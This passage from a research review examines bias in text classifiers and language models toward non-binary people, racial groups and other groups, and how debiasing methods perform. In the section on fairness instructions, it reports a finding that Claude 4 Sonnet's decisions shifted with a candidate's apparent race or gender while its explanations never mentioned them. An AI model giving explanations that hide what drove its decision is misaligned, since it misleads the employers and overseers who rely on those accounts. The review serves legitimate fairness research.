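| Augmentation, from the beginning | 86.9% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation, continued | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |

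Continued training with augmentation almost closed the gap and raised the score for all four pronouns. Performance on the original test documents fell by only about half a point. Delexicalisation failed, probably because the program was trained on tags but tested on real pronouns.

The improvement may have come partly from training on anonymous codes and neutral nouns, which appeared in both the rewritten training documents and the test documents. That could explain why the score for "hij" also rose by two points, but not the much larger gains of 14 points for "hen" and 32 for "die".

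#### How many documents did it take?

Van Boven and colleagues tested the best method again with fewer rewritten documents. The figures for the original program come from a single training run, so they differ from those above.

| Rewritten documents | hen | die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 65.8% |
| 7 | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| 15 | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| 30 | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| 62 | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| 625 | 89.9% | 89.7% |

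Each document contained only one of the two pronouns, so seven documents gave the program three or four with each pronoun. Similarly, an earlier Swedish study that van Boven and colleagues cite found that a program for labelling parts of speech learned to handle the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" once 2% of the training sentences contained it.

The improvement barely extended to pronouns missing from the training documents. On six Dutch neopronouns, the original program scored 46.7% and the best augmented one scored 53.4%. Training on three documents that used a particular neopronoun raised the average score from 49.7% to 67.3%, and training on 15 raised it to 84.5%. Developers may therefore have to retrain the program whenever a new pronoun becomes common, but they need little text each time.

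The Dutch results also complicate the explanation based on tokens. "Hen" and "die" are both single tokens, yet the original program handled them very differently. Among the neopronouns, "zhij" has three tokens and was the easiest to learn, while "zem" has one and was the hardest. "Zhij" looks like a blend of "hij" and "zij", so familiar fragments may sometimes help. Six pronouns are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

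#### Does the result carry over to text classifiers?

A coreference program has to recognise pronouns, but a classifier can often label a biography "surgeon" from words like "hospital" and "operation" even if it doesn't recognise the pronoun. Unfamiliar pronouns may therefore cause fewer errors in a classifier than in a coreference program, which would leave less for augmentation to correct.

Classifiers can fail in a different way, by learning a false association between a pronoun and a label. If most biographies with "they" in the training data describe artists, a classifier may miss surgeons who use "they". Augmentation should weaken this association by placing "they" in biographies from every profession. In the Dutch study, a language model learned an unfamiliar pronoun from a few texts, which makes this more plausible, but the study did not measure classification error rates.

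Its documents were also written about men and women, with only some words changed. Van Boven and colleagues warn that texts by real non-binary people may differ in vocabulary and style, and that their program's performance might not improve on those texts. They also note that the project did not actively involve non-binary or transgender people.

### Do classifiers misread gender-queer writers?

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied posts that use reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the insulted group now use for themselves, often with pride. They use "gender-queer" for people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people.

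The researchers started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, chose 109 that used a slur in a possibly harmless way, and inserted eight different slurs into each. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post was harmful, first supposing the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, then supposing the author did not. They marked 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

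For roughly two thirds of the posts, the right label depends on who wrote them. A classifier that uses only the text, and always gives the same text the same label, must therefore be wrong about one of the two authors.

Some posts do reveal the author's membership, for example by using "us" for the group. On 464 such posts, the classifiers should have had an easier task, but they did badly:

| Classifier | Harmful posts it flagged | Flagged posts that were harmful |
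|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 60% | 4% |
| Perspective | 47% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2, given only the post | 87% | 6% |
| LLaMA 2, given the author's identity and examples | 73% | 14% |
| Mistral, given only the post | 73% | 8% |
| Mistral, given the author's identity and examples | 33% | 19% |

Detoxify and Perspective are dedicated toxicity classifiers, and the other two are general language models. The percentages imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. Detoxify must then have flagged roughly half of the harmless ones, and Perspective nearly a fifth. Telling Mistral who wrote each post and showing it four explained examples reduced false alarms but made it miss more of the harmful posts.

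These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tweets by the same people. Dorn and colleagues started from tweets that Detoxify had already rated highly toxic, and inserting slurs made some of the posts artificial. They also had no matching set of posts by men and women who are not transgender, so the experiment does not measure a gap between groups. But it does show that the classifiers made little use of clear signs that a post was harmless.

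### Can classifiers recognise misgendering?

Misgendering means referring to someone with words that don't match their gender, such as calling a trans man "she". To recognise it, a classifier needs information about which words are right for that person. Hossain and colleagues collected 3,790 texts about 30 public figures (ten non-binary people, ten trans men and ten trans women) and paired each text with a profile listing the person's pronouns and any former name.

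Of 1,199 posts from X, 81 misgendered the person in question. Given that person's profile and some worked examples, GPT-4 found 61 of the 81 but also wrongly flagged about 53 others. It sometimes handled quotations incorrectly or linked a pronoun to the wrong person. A simple rule that flagged any post containing an unsuitable gendered word found 96% of the cases, but only 23% of the posts it flagged were real cases.

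Perspective's toxicity score, with a cutoff of 0.75, caught two of the 81 posts that contained misgendering. Its overall accuracy was still 91.6%, because most posts contained none. It missed every case in a separate set of texts written by language models, where the misgendering was polite. The score wasn't designed to detect misgendering, but a platform that relied on it would leave nearly all of the misgendering posts in place.

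The published scores combine non-binary people with trans men and trans women, and none of the 30 people uses neopronouns, so the results are weak evidence about the rarest cases. GPT-4 was better at correcting misgendering than at finding it. When given texts known to contain misgendering, it fixed 97% of them and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%.

### What happens to job applicants who use "they"?

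In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave identical résumés to language models including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They put "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after names that both men and women use, and asked each model whether it would hire the applicant, how qualified the applicant was and what salary to offer.

The models usually rated applicants with "they/them" pronouns as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference for or against hiring them compared with men. LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral offered these applicants lower salaries than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 13B offered them higher ones. These results could not have been predicted from the clearer pattern for women, whom the models were 14% more likely to hire than men.

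Gerszberg and colleagues also tried instructing the models to treat all applicants fairly, but this did not reliably reduce the differences. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the test has no correct answers, so a TPR cannot be calculated. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers thirteen models, some much newer, but its gender results compare only men and women.

### What can each family of methods do?

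In early 2024, van Boven and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts to debias language software for non-binary people, neither of which tested a text classifier. One was the Swedish study, and the other gave language models examples of how to use a person's stated pronouns.

Counterfactual augmentation has the best support. It improved how models handled gender-neutral pronouns in Dutch and Swedish, and "xe" in English when Ovalle and colleagues combined it with new tokens. It is a reasonable choice for biographies and other texts that refer to someone by pronoun. It helps little with the posts that Dorn and colleagues studied, because replacing pronouns doesn't teach a classifier how a community uses a slur.

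There is no comparable evidence for concept erasure. The papers that introduced nullspace projection, LEACE and the nonlinear methods did not test them on non-binary people, and Saillenfest and Lemberger's three-valued test used neutral words as the third class. Erasure could even do harm in hate speech detection. Signs that an author is gender-queer help to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, and a method that hid the author's gender, whether by erasure or adversarial training, could remove those signs.

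Constrained training and separate cutoffs can target the errors, for instance by limiting the share of harmless posts by non-binary people that a filter flags. The experiments that tested these methods with gender labels compared only men and women, so the methods' effect on non-binary people is unknown. Separate cutoffs might reduce false alarms on reclaimed slurs, since the same post is much less likely to be harmful if its author belongs to the group the slur targets. But the platform would need to know each author's gender identity, which many people have good reason not to disclose.

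No one has tested reweighting or oversampling on non-binary people either. The Dutch results give some reason for optimism, since a few documents were enough for a model to learn a pronoun. But a pronoun has only a handful of forms, which behave much like "he" and "she", while non-binary people's writing varies far more. Giving five tweets a thousand times the weight would not expose a classifier to that variety.

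Methods that need no group labels, such as MABR and DAFair, might help non-binary people without anyone having to identify them, but their published tests did not measure this.

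## Does the problem remain when a large language model does the classifying?

A large language model can classify texts without any training on the task. For example, a developer can give the model a biography and a list of occupations, ask for the person's occupation, and use the answer as the label. The prompt can also include some labelled examples. A third option is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled texts.

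Many leading models have closed weights, so developers can send them texts and receive answers but can't inspect or alter the network. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rules out most standard debiasing methods. Constrained training, adversaries and erasure inside the network all need access to the weights. Developers can still reword the instructions, choose the examples, delete names from the input or send some cases to a person. Separate cutoffs are possible only if the service returns a score for each text. If the provider offers fine-tuning, developers can also rebalance or rewrite the texts they upload.

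If the model's weights are open, every method remains available, though retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Using the model only to produce representations and erasing the attribute from those takes less, and Simai and colleagues did this with DeepSeek.

### Which way does the bias run?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models on real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for each model. The candidates in a pair differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or white Americans, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models released between 2024 and April 2026 significantly favoured candidates with white-sounding names, and nine favoured those with Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini,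 released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

A correction designed for GPT-3.5-turbo, such as raising the scores of Black applicants, would therefore make several newer models less fair. The small gaps for GPT-5.4-mini don't rule out fairness gerrymandering. The test covered all four combinations of two races and two genders, but the paper gives only one gap for race and one for gender.

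*Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses more groups, eight in all, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Its résumés use 40 first names for each group, 320 in total. None of the groups is non-binary.

### Six models and two combinations of attributes

Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested combinations of attributes directly. They used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a collection of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a Black man and a white woman approach the narrator, and the model has to choose who was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy drugs.

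The researchers kept 5,232 questions that cross race with gender and 2,880 that cross race with economic status, half of them ambiguous. The questions have two genders, two levels of economic status and 15 labels for race or ethnicity, some of which overlap, such as "Black" and "African American". The models date from 2024 and 2025. These are their accuracies:

| Model | Race and gender, ambiguous | Race and gender, clear | Race and status, ambiguous | Race and status, clear |
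|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 74% | 46% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 91% | 90% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 92% | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 90% | 89% | 75% |

#### Why do "unknown" answers leave little to measure?

A model with 99% accuracy on the 2,616 ambiguous questions about race and gender gets only about 26 wrong. Fifteen race labels and two genders make up to 30 groups, so there is less than one wrong answer per group on average.

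Differential fairness, which depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' rates of favourable answers, becomes meaningless here. If a model always answers "unknown", every group's rate is zero and the score is a perfect 0. If the model then gives one group a single favourable answer, the score becomes infinite. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0 and GPT-4o scored infinity, although the accuracy of both rounds to 100%.

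Boufaied and colleagues also used a measure, proposed by Kearns and colleagues, that multiplies each group's gap by that group's share of the data. All the scores were between 0 and 0.03. But with 30 groups of equal size, the score cannot exceed 1/30 (about 0.033), however large any one group's gap is.

#### Did stereotypes help or hurt?

On the clear questions about race and economic status, all six models were more accurate when the correct answer fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o, for example, got 79% of the questions right when the answer fitted a stereotype and 67% when it contradicted one. On race and gender, every model except Llama 3 was more accurate when the answer contradicted a stereotype. GPT-4o got 98% of those questions right, and 91% when the answer fitted a stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and there are reasons to doubt that it is real.

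Very few of the race and gender questions seem to have answers that contradict a stereotype. Llama 3 got 74% of all clear questions right, 74% of those that fit a stereotype and 57% of those that contradict one. If every question belongs to one of these two types, at most about 6% can contradict a stereotype, even allowing for rounding. A few unusually easy questions could then produce the reversal. For all six models, the published accuracies on these questions are also identical to the scores on a separate measure of bias, which suggests a mistake in the calculation or the table.

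That bias measure is itself hard to interpret when the questions are unbalanced. It is

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1$$

where $n_{\text{named}}$ counts the answers that name a person and $n_{\text{stereotyped}}$ those that also fit the stereotype. Five models scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on race and gender, which the paper interprets as a strong tendency towards stereotypes. But if 95% of the correct answers fit a stereotype, a model that answered every question correctly would score 0.90.

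#### What did repeated runs show?

The same prompt can produce different answers, so the researchers asked each model 448 of the questions 20 times each. On average, Llama 3 gave its most common answer to a question in only 73% of the runs, compared with 97% to nearly 100% for the others. Gemma 3 was the most consistent, but only 88% of its answers were correct, so it often repeated the same mistake.

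Repeating the questions also revealed occasional stereotyped answers. GPT-4o gave a stereotyped answer at least once on 5 of the 112 ambiguous questions with a negative theme, such as crime, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 12. Claude Sonnet 4 gave none on these questions, but gave at least one on 5 of the 112 ambiguous questions without a negative theme. If a model gives a stereotyped answer to a question 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it.

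#### How close is this to real classification?

Multiple-choice questions only approximate the work of a deployed classifier. A hate speech filter usually has to choose between two labels and can't answer "unknown" unless the developer has arranged for a person to review uncertain cases. Many BBQ questions state a person's race or gender outright, though some signal it only through names, whereas a biography or tweet may reveal it only through topics or dialect. High accuracy on BBQ therefore doesn't show that a model recognises surgeons from every group equally often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still includes BBQ among its bias tests.

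### Can instructions make a model fair?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled one of two races and one of two genders.

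With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With the same instructions, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, as in most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

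Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

Deleting names is another option for closed models, but other details can also signal race. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni group, the open-weight models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions over those from two mainly white ones. The colleges may differ in more than the race of their students, though the researchers chose pairs from the same cities with broadly similar academic standing.

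These models are more than a year old, so the size of the gaps may not apply to current ones. An instruction that passes a simple test still needs testing with the full prompt the employer will use.

### Does the choice of examples matter?

It does, but Aguirre and colleagues could not find a rule that reliably helped. They tested older models, from 2023 or before, on biographies with two genders, tweets in two dialects, and posts that target several racial groups. Each prompt contained either no examples or ten. The table gives the largest difference in TPR between racial groups, in percentage points, when three of the models looked for toxic posts:

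| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | Flan-UL2 | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 |
| Random | 19.5 | 16.2 | 28.9 |
| Most similar to the post | 26.2 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| As varied as possible | 19.2 | 16.5 | 50.8 |
| Same racial group as the post | 17.9 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 21.4 | 17.4 | 18.5 |

Flan-UL2 had its smallest gap with examples similar to the post, but GPT-3.5-turbo had its largest. Across all the models and datasets, adding random examples improved performance about 70% of the time but made fairness worse about 60% of the time. Some of the fairest results were useless because the model classified so poorly. UL2, for example, had no gap with two of the selection methods but performed worse than random guessing.

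Experiments on tables of personal data had more success. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that including more positive examples of women raised the rate at which the model selected women, eventually above the rate for men. In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024), adding examples from a minority group improved fairness without reducing accuracy. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) describes a procedure that equalises the share of positive examples in each group by changing some labels, which can mean deliberately showing the model wrong answers.

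These methods become hard to use with many groups. With 60 groups and two labels, a prompt needs 120 examples to include one for each combination of group and label. So few examples per group also can't show how varied the group's texts are.

### Editing the model's internal activations

If the weights are open, a developer can change the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. Karvonen and Marks did this without retraining. For each attribute, they calculated the average activation for each of the two groups on a set of artificial texts. They divided the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of each number in the vector, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $u_d$. The edit replaces an activation $v$ by

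$$v' = v-\sum_{d}\left(v\cdot u_d-b_d\right)u_d$$

where $d$ is race or gender and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u_d$. Suppose texts about white candidates average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 1. The edit moves every activation to 2. Setting this component to 0 instead, as simple erasure would, severely damaged the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because it produced activations unlike any they normally compute.

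The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was a college, even though the researchers had calculated the directions from different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers tested the edit only on four open-weight models (Gemma 2, Mistral Small and two versions of Gemma 3) because they could not edit the commercial ones.

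Unlike LEACE, the edit does not guarantee equal group averages, because dividing by the standard deviations usually changes the direction. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they covered only two races and two genders, and suggest removing several directions at once for attributes with more values. The midpoint would then have to be replaced by an average over all the groups. Editing race and gender separately could also leave information about their combination, as in the example of $x=ab$, but they did not test for this.

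### Does reducing one bias increase others?

The problem can remain. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One method added instructions to the prompt, two removed a direction from the activations, and one edited the weights. Each targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers measured the effect on all four. The directions came from contrasting pairs, such as "Black person" and "White person", so each attribute had only one direction.

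The measure, ICAT, combines a coherence score $L$, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one, with a stereotype score $S$, the percentage in which it prefers a stereotyped continuation to one that contradicts the stereotype:

$$\mathrm{ICAT}=L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

The score significantly improved for the targeted attribute in only 20.6% of the experiments. It significantly worsened in 31.5% of the measurements on other attributes.

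A lower ICAT score doesn't always mean more bias. If $L$ is 90 and $S$ is 60, the score is 72. If debiasing brings $S$ to the ideal 50 but reduces $L$ to 70, the score falls to 70, even though the preference for stereotypes has disappeared. Some of the damage to other attributes may therefore be a general loss of coherence. The religion results are noisy because they are based on 78 examples. None of the tests measured classification errors.

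In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024 on BBQ questions about men and women. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Accuracy then rose on all the other attributes they tested, including race, religion and disability.

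Despite the overall gains, accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. In Llama 3.1, it also fell on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability. This may be because half of the training questions had a clear answer, so the training also rewarded naming a person instead of answering "unknown". That would help on clear questions but hurt on ambiguous ones, which is consistent with the larger gains on clear questions.

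Paraschou and colleagues kept questions about transgender people out of the training data and tested the models on those questions separately. Accuracy on them rose in all three models, so training on questions about men and women carried over to some extent. But all the questions came from the same benchmark, and part of the gain came from learning its format. Before training, Mistral 7B often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed. Training raised its share of valid answers to the questions about transgender people by almost nine percentage points.
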